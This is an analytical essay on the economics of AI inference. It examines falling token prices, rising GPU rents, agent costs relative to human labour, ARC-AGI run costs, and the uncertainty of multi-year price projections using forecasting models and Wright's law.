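Neither index holds quality constant, so both mix price cuts with changes in what people buy. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Roytburg that the decline came partly from AI companies being forced to cut prices and partly from customers trading down to simpler models. OpenRouter's Chris Clark told Phillips that the growing use of agents also contributed, because they read mostly cheap cached input.

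Ramp's own data limit how much trading down can explain. The share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. If the cheaper models were free, this shift would lower the average price by:

1 − 0.45/0.53 = 15%

The effect is smaller at any real price for the cheaper models, and it is 9% if frontier tokens cost four times as much as the others. But OpenAI's average price fell 38% between the start of August and early September, and Anthropic's fell 22%. Price cuts, cached input and switching among the cheaper models must account for most of the rest of the decline, unless these companies' customers switched from frontier to cheaper models much more than businesses in general did.

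By September, businesses paid OpenAI an average of 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 90 cents. Roytburg reports that throughout the year Anthropic had charged nearly double what OpenAI did. Anthropic kept much of its revenue per token during the summer, when OpenAI's was falling faster. Its higher average price doesn't show that its margin is higher, because its customers may be using larger models.

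Total spending shows the pressure on sellers more clearly. Kharazian told Phillips that in August and September, for the first time, businesses used more tokens without spending more. When a seller produces more tokens for the same revenue, its margin shrinks unless the cost of producing each token falls.

### Rising rents for GPUs

Over the same year, the price of renting GPUs went up. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that rents and token prices moved in opposite directions in 2026. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that in November, rents at companies outside the largest cloud providers rose 4.4% for NVIDIA's A100, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the newer B200, while the usage-weighted average token price fell 39%.

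So a lower hourly price for computing can't be the reason that tokens got cheaper. The hardware factor in the MIT decomposition is based on purchase prices and assumes that computing costs fall every year. But for a company that rents the same kind of chip as before, that cost has been rising.

Phillips concludes that the AI industry's cost structure is "underwater" and getting worse. That may be right, but these two trends don't prove it, because the cost of a token depends on how many tokens a GPU produces per hour as well as on its hourly rent. In the earlier example, a GPU rented at $3 an hour produced a million tokens for $0.83. If the rent rises 10% but better software doubles the output, the cost per million tokens falls to $0.46.

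The November figures show how much output would have to rise. Customers used 79% more tokens than in October and spent 8% more. If each GPU had produced tokens at the same rate as before, the sellers would have needed 79% more GPU time, at rents 7–11% higher for the newer chips. Their computing bill would have roughly doubled. To keep their margins, they had to get about 1.8 times as many tokens out of each hour:

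1.79 × 1.09 / 1.08 = 1.8

That would be a very large engineering gain for one month. But usage shifted towards small models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Tencent's Hy4 Flash, which need less computation per token, so output per hour could have risen a lot without any new technique. The figures are consistent with thinner margins, but also with stable margins on a cheaper mix of models.

Rising GPU rents are weak evidence that profit margins haven't collapsed. A company that rents GPUs only to sell tokens, and has to cover its costs, won't pay more for an hour unless it can earn more in that hour. If most renters were in this position, output per hour must have grown faster than token prices fell. But developers also rent GPUs to train models, and companies with money from investors can rent them at a loss while they compete for customers.

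Many sellers don't pay the current rent for chips. A company that owns its chips or signed a long contract before rents rose has the same computing bill as before, so it can afford to cut prices for longer than a rival that rents by the month. It does give up the higher rent it could collect by leasing those chips to somebody else. A company with a contract will also have to pay the higher rent itself once the contract ends.

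None of this establishes what OpenAI or Anthropic earns on a token. OpenAI's announcements give savings in percentages but no cost per token. Phillips' judgement of the industry also covers borrowing and data centre construction, on which a company can lose money even if it sells every token for more than the cost of serving it. The best numerical clue is still Luna's price cut, which implies that either the launch price was at least 3.5 times the cost of serving or the current price is below cost.

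Either way, competition can push prices down only so much further. A seller that charges five times its costs can cut its price fivefold before it loses money on each token. If competition lowered prices 2.5-fold a year, the MIT method's estimate for AIME, it would use up that margin in less than two years. After that, prices could fall only as fast as costs, and sellers that had gone below cost to win customers would have to raise their prices.

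## Checking whether the newest capabilities are getting cheaper too

The declines measured so far are for capabilities that were already on sale. The best available results can get more expensive over the same period, because a new model may reach a higher score by doing more computation. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of inference becoming ten times cheaper while a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. They estimate that the cost of running the best model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year on their three benchmarks, while the cost of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold.

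The evidence is disputed for agents, which do longer jobs. The better analysis so far suggests that their work hasn't become more expensive relative to human labour, at least on the tasks METR uses. But the first model to solve nearly all of a set of unfamiliar puzzle games cost up to about 20 times as much as the people who had tested the games.

### What record scores cost

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rising cost of record scores to larger models and longer reasoning. Longer reasoning is probably the bigger cause, because the leading models' prices per token have hardly risen since 2021. The range of 3 to 18 is rough, because only seven models in their data set a record on GPQA Diamond, and only five did on each of the other benchmarks. Some of the sums are also tiny, with a median cost of 8 cents to run GPQA Diamond among models that were ever on its price-performance frontier.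 On SWE-bench Verified, a few models cost thousands of dollars to run, though the average stayed roughly constant.

To see how much of the progress went along with higher spending, they ran their reversed regression, which predicts the score, first without the cost and then with it:

logit(score) = α + β₁ · t + error

logit(score) = α + β₂ · t + β₃ · log(cost) + error

Here β₁ is the yearly gain in the logit of the score, whatever the models cost to run, and β₂ is the yearly gain at a fixed cost. If β₂ is much smaller than β₁, a lot of the progress came with higher spending. These are the results for models on the price-performance frontier:

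| Benchmark | Yearly gain | Yearly gain at fixed cost | Gain from tenfold spending | Implied yearly rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 12-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 1.9-fold |
| AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 1.8-fold |

Holding the cost fixed cuts the yearly gain by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by less than a fifth on the other two benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding benefited more from reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method that doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

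The last column points to a simpler explanation, which is that spending rose about twelvefold a year on GPQA Diamond and only about twofold on the other benchmarks. When two regressions use the same data, the difference between β₁ and β₂ equals β₃ multiplied by the yearly rise in log cost. For GPQA Diamond, this rise is (1.30 − 0.68)/0.57 = 1.09, and 10^1.09 is about 12. Extra spending went with a larger gain on AIME than on GPQA Diamond, but spending on AIME rose much less. Reinforcement learning may not be the reason, because it often teaches models to write longer answers, which cost more.

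The finding that half of the progress is associated with spending also applies to the whole price-performance frontier, which includes many cheap models. For the seven models that set GPQA Diamond records, the yearly gain is 1.00 with or without adjusting for cost. Seven models are too few to show that spending didn't matter, but they provide no evidence that it drove the records.

### Ord's hourly costs

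On a benchmark like GPQA Diamond, the questions stay the same size. Agents take on longer jobs every year, so their bills could rise even if they were getting no worse as value for money. In December 2025, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford tried to separate the two effects in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*

Ord starts from METR's time horizons. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's headline figures show the longest horizon a model can reach, largely regardless of cost. Ord proposes calculating an hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the horizon by the horizon's length. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, AI becomes less competitive with people, even though it can do longer tasks.

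METR had published a chart showing the horizon, h, that several models reached with different budgets, x. The hourly cost at any point on a model's curve is

hourly cost = x / h(x)

Ord picks out two points on each curve. The sweet spot is the budget with the lowest hourly cost. Up to that point, doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon, and beyond it the gain is smaller. The saturation point is the higher budget at which spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits the 1% is arbitrary.

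At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs rise steeply beyond those points. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour where its curve flattens out, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 goes from about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so its total cost per task rises about 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, for tasks less than three times as long.

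The models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical uses of agents will fall further behind METR's trend.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord neither plotted hourly cost against release date nor fitted a trend line. METR had also estimated the costs of the OpenAI reasoning models from those of o1, an expensive model, so Ord warns that their true costs could be several times lower. Some curves turn upwards at the end because certain models give their answer only when the budget is nearly gone, which makes it hard to tell where those curves level off.

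### The budget and the bill

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data reaches the opposite conclusion. Its main objection is that x in Ord's formula is the most an agent is allowed to spend on any one task, which can be far more than it normally spends.

Suppose an agent usually spends $2 on a task of 1.6 hours, but also completes some four-hour tasks for $40 each. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of all lengths, so the four-hour successes help to raise the horizon to 1.6 hours. With a $10 limit, they would count as failures and the horizon would be shorter. Ord's method therefore uses the $40 budget:

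$40 / 1.6 hours = $25 an hour

But the agent does 1.6-hour tasks for $1.25 an hour. The $25 figure comes from dividing the cost of a long task by the length of a short one.

The difference is similar in the real data. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while under Ord's method, reaching a horizon in that range takes a budget of more than $10. Across the models in the reanalysis, the method overstates the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Ord's trend would still hold if the factor were the same for every model, but it varies so much that the trend is unreliable too.

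The reanalysis instead divides the cost of each successful run by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For tasks close to each model's own 50% horizon, the median ratio for current frontier models is about 3%. This ratio has not trended upward, even as horizons have grown from minutes to hours.

Another test limits what the agent can spend. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which

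P(success) × P(within the limit, given success) ≥ 50%

Since 2024, this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending is unlimited or limited to as little as 1/32 of the human cost. For a human paid $120 an hour, that lowest limit is $3.75 per hour of human work. If higher spending had been driving METR's trend, a tight limit should have slowed it considerably, so this is the best evidence against Ord's conclusion.

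The 3% figure itself is less reliable because it includes only successful runs. Agents are probably more likely to succeed on tasks that happen to be cheap, so these runs may not be typical. At a 50% success rate, a buyer also pays for an average of one failure per success. Each success then costs 6% of the human price if failures cost the same as successes, and 12% if they cost three times as much. Including failures raises the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but the ratio still shows no upward trend. Counting only successes should also affect the trend less than the level, since about half of the runs fail near any model's 50% horizon.

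METR's data also give only a total token count for each run. The reanalysis multiplies that total by the average of the input and output prices, as if agents read and wrote equal amounts. But agents mostly reread cached text, which providers bill at a large discount. If METR's totals include this text, the true costs are lower than the reanalysis estimates.

Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis. In a February online discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he described the original result more cautiously as "weak evidence of a noisy trend". He added that METR's horizons could keep growing partly through higher spending, because a benchmark that ignores cost wouldn't show the problem. He expected a noticeable slowdown in 2027 or later. These comments don't answer the objection about budgets, and the affordable horizons count against the idea that spending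 explains the growth.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* agrees with the reanalysis. The MIT results don't contradict it. Spending on GPQA Diamond rose while the questions stayed the same, but it started so low that it could rise a lot before hiring an expert became cheaper.

Even at a ratio of 3%, a company may not be able to hand over its two-hour tasks to an agent with a two-hour horizon. In a January note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) says some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, especially when mistakes are costly and hard to spot. The full cost also includes the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output.

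### How long a high price lasts

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI gave a different reply to Ord in February 2026. Every model in Ord's analysis was among the best when it came out, so the analysis can't show how quickly the same work became cheaper afterwards. Denain imagines that the first AI to perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model does it for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's 5- to 10-fold range, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the bottom of the range, it costs $10,000 and then $2,000.

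If a new capability costs K times as much as a person, and its cost falls F-fold a year, the wait until it matches the human price is

wait in years = ln K / ln F

In Ord's most expensive example, o3 costs $350 an hour, 2.9 times as much as the engineer. If that figure is right, o3's cost would fall to the engineer's in eight months at a fivefold annual decline, and in less than six months at a tenfold one. The wait would be even shorter if costs fall faster when a capability is new, as Roodman and Bye found.

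But Ord worries that K keeps growing. If K triples every year and costs fall fivefold a year, a capability that arrives a year later would take ln 3/ln 5, or 0.68 years (about eight months), longer to become affordable. Denain's reply is enough only if K is stable, which the reanalysis suggests it is. F is also uncertain for agents, because the MIT estimate for SWE-bench Verified is too imprecise to rule out no decline.

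Ord expects the burden to last because he thinks developers have few alternatives to longer reasoning. He draws on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

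Denain considers this too little data to support such a large number. OpenAI had removed the values from the horizontal axes, and the charts contain only a few points. Developers have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since then. In one study that Denain cites, scores rose more than twice as fast with added computation under a newer training method than under an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

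### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Another argument is that falling token prices can't make long tasks affordable, because agents fail at them too often. It comes from an earlier paper. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fit a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human working time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length L is

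P(success) = 2^(−L/T)

A task twice as long as the horizon succeeds a quarter of the time, and one four times as long succeeds a sixteenth of the time. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combines this with the price of inference. If an attempt costs c dollars per hour of human work, and the buyer retries until the agent succeeds, the average cost is

cost per success = c · L · 2^(L/T)

The human cost grows in proportion to L, while the agent's cost grows exponentially, so beyond some length the person is always cheaper.

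In Stakenborg's base case, an agent with a five-hour horizon takes 80 steps per hour of human work, at 22 cents each, so c is $17.60. The person costs $150 an hour. For a 40-hour task, the calculation (leaving out the cost of checking) is:

cost per attempt: 40 × $17.60 = $704

attempts needed: 2^(40/5) = 256

cost per success: 256 × $704 = about $180,000

human cost: 40 × $150 = $6,000

Tokens would have to get 30 times cheaper for the agent to match the person's cost, which would take about 18 months if prices fall tenfold a year. Lengthening the horizon helps far more. With a 20-hour horizon, the agent needs four attempts on average, which cost $2,816 in total. Reaching that horizon takes two doublings, or about six months at the pace in the reanalysis.

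The longest task on which the agent is no more expensive than a person who earns w an hour is

L = T · log₂(w/c)

In the base case, the limit is 15.5 hours. Making tokens ten times cheaper adds T · log₂(10), or 16.6 hours. Each further tenfold drop in price adds another 16.6 hours, so the limit grows linearly as the price falls exponentially.

The exact shape of the failure rate matters a great deal here. In the February discussion, Ord said that Gus Hamilton, who had reanalysed the same data, had shown fairly convincingly that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton's version is

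P(success) = 2^(−(L/T)^κ)

Setting κ = 1 gives the constant failure rate. Hamilton estimates that κ is between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. At 0.7, the 40-hour task takes about 20 attempts instead of 256 and costs about $13,700, so tokens only have to get 2.3 times cheaper.

The table shows the longest task, in hours, on which the agent costs no more than the person. In the bottom half, someone also checks every attempt, which takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task.

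| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **No checking** | | |
| Base case | 15.5 | 25 |
| Tokens ten times cheaper | 32 | 71 |
| Horizon doubled | 31 | 50 |
| **With checking** | | |
| Base case | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Tokens ten times cheaper | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| Horizon doubled | 16.6 | 20.6 |

If the work isn't checked and the failure rate stays constant during a task, cheaper tokens make only slightly longer tasks feasible. If the rate instead falls during the task, a tenfold price cut almost triples the feasible length, a larger gain than doubling the horizon gives.

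The claim holds up better when the cost of checking is included. The checker costs $30 per hour of task length, compared with $17.60 for the tokens, and cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of the checker. With the falling rate, even free tokens would raise the limit only from 10.3 to 16.7 hours. The top half of the table is therefore closer to coding with good automatic tests, and the bottom half is closer to work that somebody has to read.

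Stakenborg's five-hour horizon was at the upper end for the best agents in early 2026 and is probably out of date. All the limits in the table are proportional to the horizon, so a 20-hour horizon would make them four times longer.

The model also implies that agents work reliably only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizon. With a five-hour 50% horizon and a constant failure rate, an agent reaches METR's 98% threshold only on tasks shorter than about nine minutes. With κ = 0.7, the limit is about two minutes, because more of the failures come early in the task. The data provide little evidence about such high success rates, and Ord notes that Hamilton's and METR's estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20.

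### What the newest agents cost

Cost per task has moved in both directions between recent model releases. It rose 20% from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 because Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without the cut in the price of cached input, the rise would have been about 64%, according to figures from Artificial Analysis (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Neither change is close to a threefold rise in a year.

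The ARC-AGI tests are a better place to look for high initial prices. People can solve their puzzles without special knowledge, but the puzzles were at first very hard for AI systems. According to Gundlach and colleagues, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI in 2024. Small systems built for the purpose can be far cheaper. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 competition winner scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for 20 cents a task. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, though ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model cost slightly more than earlier leaders with similar results.

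ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on it, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of 55 games at more than $10,000. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results at different levels of reasoning effort and with two versions of the software that connects it to the games.

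| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

More reasoning made the whole run cheaper, the reverse of the usual pattern, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it. The software mattered even more. The standard version let Astra carry forward only its own written notes between requests, while the other version also kept its hidden reasoning and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both versions solved. Much of the initial price of a new capability can therefore come from running the model inefficiently, which developers can fix without a better model.

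Astra was still expensive compared with people. If the test set still had 55 games, the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. A completed game therefore cost at least $17.78 with human testers, and up to 19 times as much with Astra. The testers got through about nine games in 90 minutes, or one every ten minutes, so Astra's price was equivalent to roughly $2,000 per hour of human work. That is far above Ord's $350 for o3. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the ratio of AI cost to human cost was 3%. Part of the gap arises because the testers were members of the public, whose wages are lower than software engineers', but most of it comes from how much computation Astra needed for a ten-minute game.

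The price has probably fallen a lot since. ARC Prize's *Results* shows GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.4% on September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's result. Sol's list prices are a fifth of Astra's, so it would have cost about $68 per game if it used the same number of tokens. This is a rough estimate, because *Results* doesn't give the actual costs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, had reached only 5.8% by mid-October, so it wasn't yet a serious competitor for this kind of work.

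## Projecting prices several years ahead

The table shows how much a projection depends on the yearly rate of price decline by giving the cost of a $50,000 task, imagined by Denain of Epoch AI, at four rates. Tenfold and fivefold are the ends of Denain's range, threefold is close to the MIT estimate for algorithms alone, and 1.67-fold is the rate of Zhu's main hedonic index.

| Annual reduction factor | After one year | After two years | After three years | Wait until it costs $1,000 |
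|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,000 | $500 | $50 | 1.7 years |
| 5 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 | 2.4 years |
| 3 | $16,700 | $5,600 | $1,850 | 3.6 years |
| 1.67 | $30,000 | $18,000 | $10,800 | 7.7 years |

After three years, the highest projected price is more than 200 times the lowest. The waiting times differ only by a factor of 4.5, because the time it takes to reach a given price is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which prices fall each year. Someone who is unsure of the rate can therefore predict when a task will become affordable more precisely than what it will cost on a given date.

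Roodman and Bye compare a thirteenfold annual decline to the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $296 in two years. After a third year, the car would cost $23.

### How far a projection can miss

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work out how the error in such a projection grows. In their model, the price falls by a constant average amount each year in logs, plus or minus a random shock:

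ln(price next year) = ln(price this year) − b + shock

The shocks accumulate. If the price drops unusually far one year, the next year's decline starts from that lower level. This is a random walk with drift, where the drift is b. A forecaster estimates b as the average of the last m yearly changes. If the shocks have a standard deviation of s, the variance of the forecast error t years ahead is

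s² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in b, which affects every year of the forecast, so this term grows with the square of t. The two terms are equal for a forecast three years ahead based on three yearly changes.

Suppose that s is 0.5. This is an assumption, and it means that in about two years out of three, the price ends up within a factor of 1.65 of where the trend would have put it. Then:

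variance: 0.5² × (3 + 3²/3) = 1.5

standard deviation: 1.22

95% range: e^(1.96 × 1.22) = 11-fold either way

At a fivefold annual decline, the $50,000 task would cost $400 after three years, with a range from $36 to $4,400.

Even this range is too narrow, because three yearly changes also give a poor estimate of s. If the 0.5 is estimated from those three changes, the errors follow a Student t distribution with m − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom. The multiplier for a 95% range is then 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the range becomes about 190-fold either way. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected squared error includes a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). With m = 3 the denominator is zero, so the expected squared error is infinite.

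Using monthly prices solves only part of the problem. The average change depends only on the first and last prices, so splitting three years into 36 months gives the same b with the same error. Monthly prices do give a better estimate of s, which would bring the range back towards elevenfold if each month's change were independent of the others. That independence is doubtful because AI prices tend to fall in bursts.

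Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on past data for 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to good and bad years coming in runs. Doubling the variance in the AI example widens the range from 11-fold to 30-fold.

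They also found that technologies with faster price declines have larger shocks. A straight line through their data gives

s = 0.02 + 0.76 × log rate

This formula gives an s of 0.5 for a price that falls 1.9-fold a year and 1.24 for one that falls fivefold. No technology in the data improved as fast as fivefold a year, so the 1.24 is an extrapolation. A curve fitted to the same data gives 0.71 instead.

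| Choice of s | 95% range after three years | Cost of the $50,000 task at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, assumed | 11-fold either way | $36 to $4,400 |
| 0.5, with squared errors doubled | 30-fold | $13 to $12,000 |
| 0.71, from the curve | 31-fold | $13 to $12,300 |
| 0.5, estimated from three changes | 190-fold | $2 to $78,000 |
| 1.24, from the straight line | 390-fold | $1 to $156,000 |

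The price of matching GPT-3's MMLU score is one of the few AI price series that cover three full years. In Epoch AI's data, the lowest price was $60 per million tokens in late November 2021, $20 a year later, $0.56 a year after that, and $0.07 in November 2024. The yearly log changes are 1.10, 3.58 and 2.08, and their standard deviation, s, is 1.25. Using early December prices instead raises s to 2.04, because a $0.20 model appeared on December 1, 2023. Since moving the dates by less than two weeks raises the estimate by more than half, three years of one price series are not enough to tell how large the shocks are.

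The upper ends of the widest ranges are unrealistic because they imply that the task will cost more than it does today. Sellers would have to raise prices on, or withdraw, every model that can do it. This happens to individual models but is unlikely across a whole market for three years. A range of 30-fold in either direction is a reasonable compromise. Around a fivefold trend, it corresponds to average declines of 1.6- to 16-fold a year, which covers most published estimates that span more than a year.

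### What happens if growth in use slows

All of these projections make the price depend on time. Wright's law makes it depend on experience: each doubling of the total amount ever produced cuts the price by the same percentage. In symbols,

ln(price) = a − w × ln(cumulative output)

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that an experience curve, which relates price to cumulative output, is equivalent to a time trend when output grows steadily. If cumulative output grows at a log rate of r, the price falls at a log rate of w × r, where w is the curve's exponent. They estimate w at 0.85 for transistors, 0.68 for DRAM (computer memory) and 0.91 for hard disks, so each doubling of cumulative output cut the price by 44%, 38% and 47% respectively.

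In forecasts for 51 products, Wright's law did only slightly better than a time trend, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the actual future output, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Output had grown so steadily for most products that the two methods gave nearly the same forecasts.

The two methods do differ if growth changes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Suppose that output has been growing at the same rate while prices fell fivefold a year. Then

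w = ln 5 / ln 4.6 = 1.05

and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the price by about 52%. The table shows the cost of the $50,000 task after three years if growth continues or slows.

| Yearly output | Growth in cumulative output over three years | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under a time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 4.6-fold a year | 97-fold | $400 | $400 |
| Slows to twofold a year | 12-fold | $3,650 | $400 |
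| Stays at last year's level | 3.3-fold | $14,000 | $400 |

Even if output stays flat, the price falls 3.6-fold over the three years, because most of the output so far is very recent, so another year at the same level adds a lot to the total. But the decline slows, from 1.8-fold in the first year to 1.3-fold in the third.

Wright's law may not describe AI. Many of the savings come from research and from training better small models, neither of which depends on having processed more tokens. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since lower prices lead people to use more AI. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite research on technologies that improved a lot before production grew. But revenue from inference helps pay for AI research, and more customers allow larger batches, so a sharp fall in growth would probably slow the price decline somewhat, even if by less than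 the table suggests.

At the moment, a chip shortage is a more likely cause of such a slowdown than weak demand, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. For a forecast that assumes growth will continue as usual, a time trend is simpler than Wright's law and about as accurate. Wright's law is more useful for estimating what would happen to prices if growth slowed or sped up.

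### How long fast declines have lasted

Several prices in computing fell for decades. The table gives average rates of decline from Farmer and Lafond's data and the total falls calculated from those rates.

| Technology | Length of record | Average annual reduction factor | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 years | 1.65 | About 100 million-fold |
| DRAM | 37 years | 1.6 | About 10 million-fold |
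| Hard disks | 20 years | 1.8 | About 60,000-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 13 years | 2.3 | About 24,000-fold |
| Laser diodes | 13 years | 1.4 | About 75-fold |

These lengths cover only the years with data, so the declines may have lasted longer. The rates of decline are averages, and the DNA sequencing price moved so irregularly that its s (0.83) was about as large as its yearly decline (0.84).

None of these prices fell by close to fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye describe the decline in AI prices as four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century up to 1973. These must be ratios of log rates, because dividing the annual factor of 13 by 54 would give 0.24, which would mean that electricity became about four times more expensive every year. Dividing the log rate by 54 instead gives a more plausible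 fall of about 5% a year.

Computing prices fell for 37 years, so the history of computing is encouraging for anyone who expects AI prices to keep falling after only three. It is much less encouraging when judged by the size of the fall. Roodman and Bye's average rate compounds to about 2,200-fold over the three years they measured. At that pace, AI would reach the transistor's total of 100 million-fold around the end of 2030, and no technology in the table offers a precedent for a larger fall.

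The sample also favours long declines. Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from a collection of published cost histories, and people are more likely to compile a long price history for a technology that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 of 66 technologies because the evidence of improvement was too weak. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

The pace of AI price declines may already have changed more than once. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds a break in the trend in May 2024, around the time of GPT-4o's launch and DeepSeek's entry into the market at 14 cents per million input tokens. Du's index of how much quality a dollar buys then rose 4.1-fold between the first and last quarters of 2024, but only 3.5% over the following year. The near-standstill in 2025 is hard to believe, because Zhu's index fell about 2.4-fold that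 year. Du compares prices per token and judges all models against a few very cheap ones, so a lack of new record lows could make progress seem to stop. Both studies show the decline coming in bursts, and Zhu's index was flat in early 2026. A single year's change is therefore weak evidence that the trend has ended or sped up.

### Projecting each cause separately

Projecting from a single trend line means assuming that every cause of the decline can continue at the same rate. The table instead gives hardware, algorithms and profit margins their own rates and limits, which makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. The rates are illustrative, and the middle column uses the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year.

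| | Cautious | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, each year | No change | 1.45-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Algorithms, each year | 3-fold, then 2-fold, then 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Margins, over all three years | No change | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| Total fall after three years | 9-fold | 165-fold | 1,470-fold |
| Cost of the $50,000 task | $5,600 | $300 | $34 |
| Average annual reduction factor | 2.1 | 5.5 | 11.4 |

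The cautious column includes no gain from hardware because GPU rental prices rose in 2026, and chip shortages could keep them high. The middle column uses the recent trend in the price of computing performance. Even that trend may understate the gain for agents. Epoch AI found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the same year that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent capacity as before.

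Algorithms matter most because their rate of improvement is the highest and compounds, but they are also the hardest to predict. The cautious column assumes that one-time savings, such as lower precision, run out and that developers find fewer new savings to replace them each year.

A projection should cap the total price decline from shrinking margins rather than compound it every year, because a seller can give up a margin only once. The MIT estimate for AIME is a price decline of 11.7-fold a year, of which competition contributes 2.5-fold. Over three years, that rate produces a 1,600-fold decline and brings the $50,000 task down to $31. If markups can shrink only fivefold in total, the decline is about 520-fold and the task costs $96.

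Electricity sets another limit. SemiAnalysis's figures for DeepSeek-R1 on NVIDIA's GB300 put the cost at 8 cents per million tokens, with each chip costing $2.31 an hour. Each chip must therefore process about 29 million tokens an hour. Assume that it draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the other equipment, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then:

energy: 2 kWh / 29 million tokens = 0.07 kWh per million tokens, or 0.25 joules per token

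electricity cost: 0.07 × $0.08 = about half a cent per million tokens

Electricity is then about 7% of the total cost. If everything else, including the chips, became free but each token still took the same energy, the cost could fall only about 14-fold. It would reach that floor in 14 months if it fell tenfold a year, or in 20 months if it fell fivefold a year.

This floor falls, however, as chips and models become more efficient. If prices fell fivefold a year for three years, they would fall 125-fold in total, so the energy needed for a given result would have to fall at least ninefold (125/14). This seems feasible because NVIDIA reports more than a tenfold gain in tokens per watt on agent tasks from its latest generation alone, and smaller models and shorter answers also save energy. Energy is therefore unlikely to stop the decline within three years, but over a longer period, prices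 can fall only about as fast as energy use per task.

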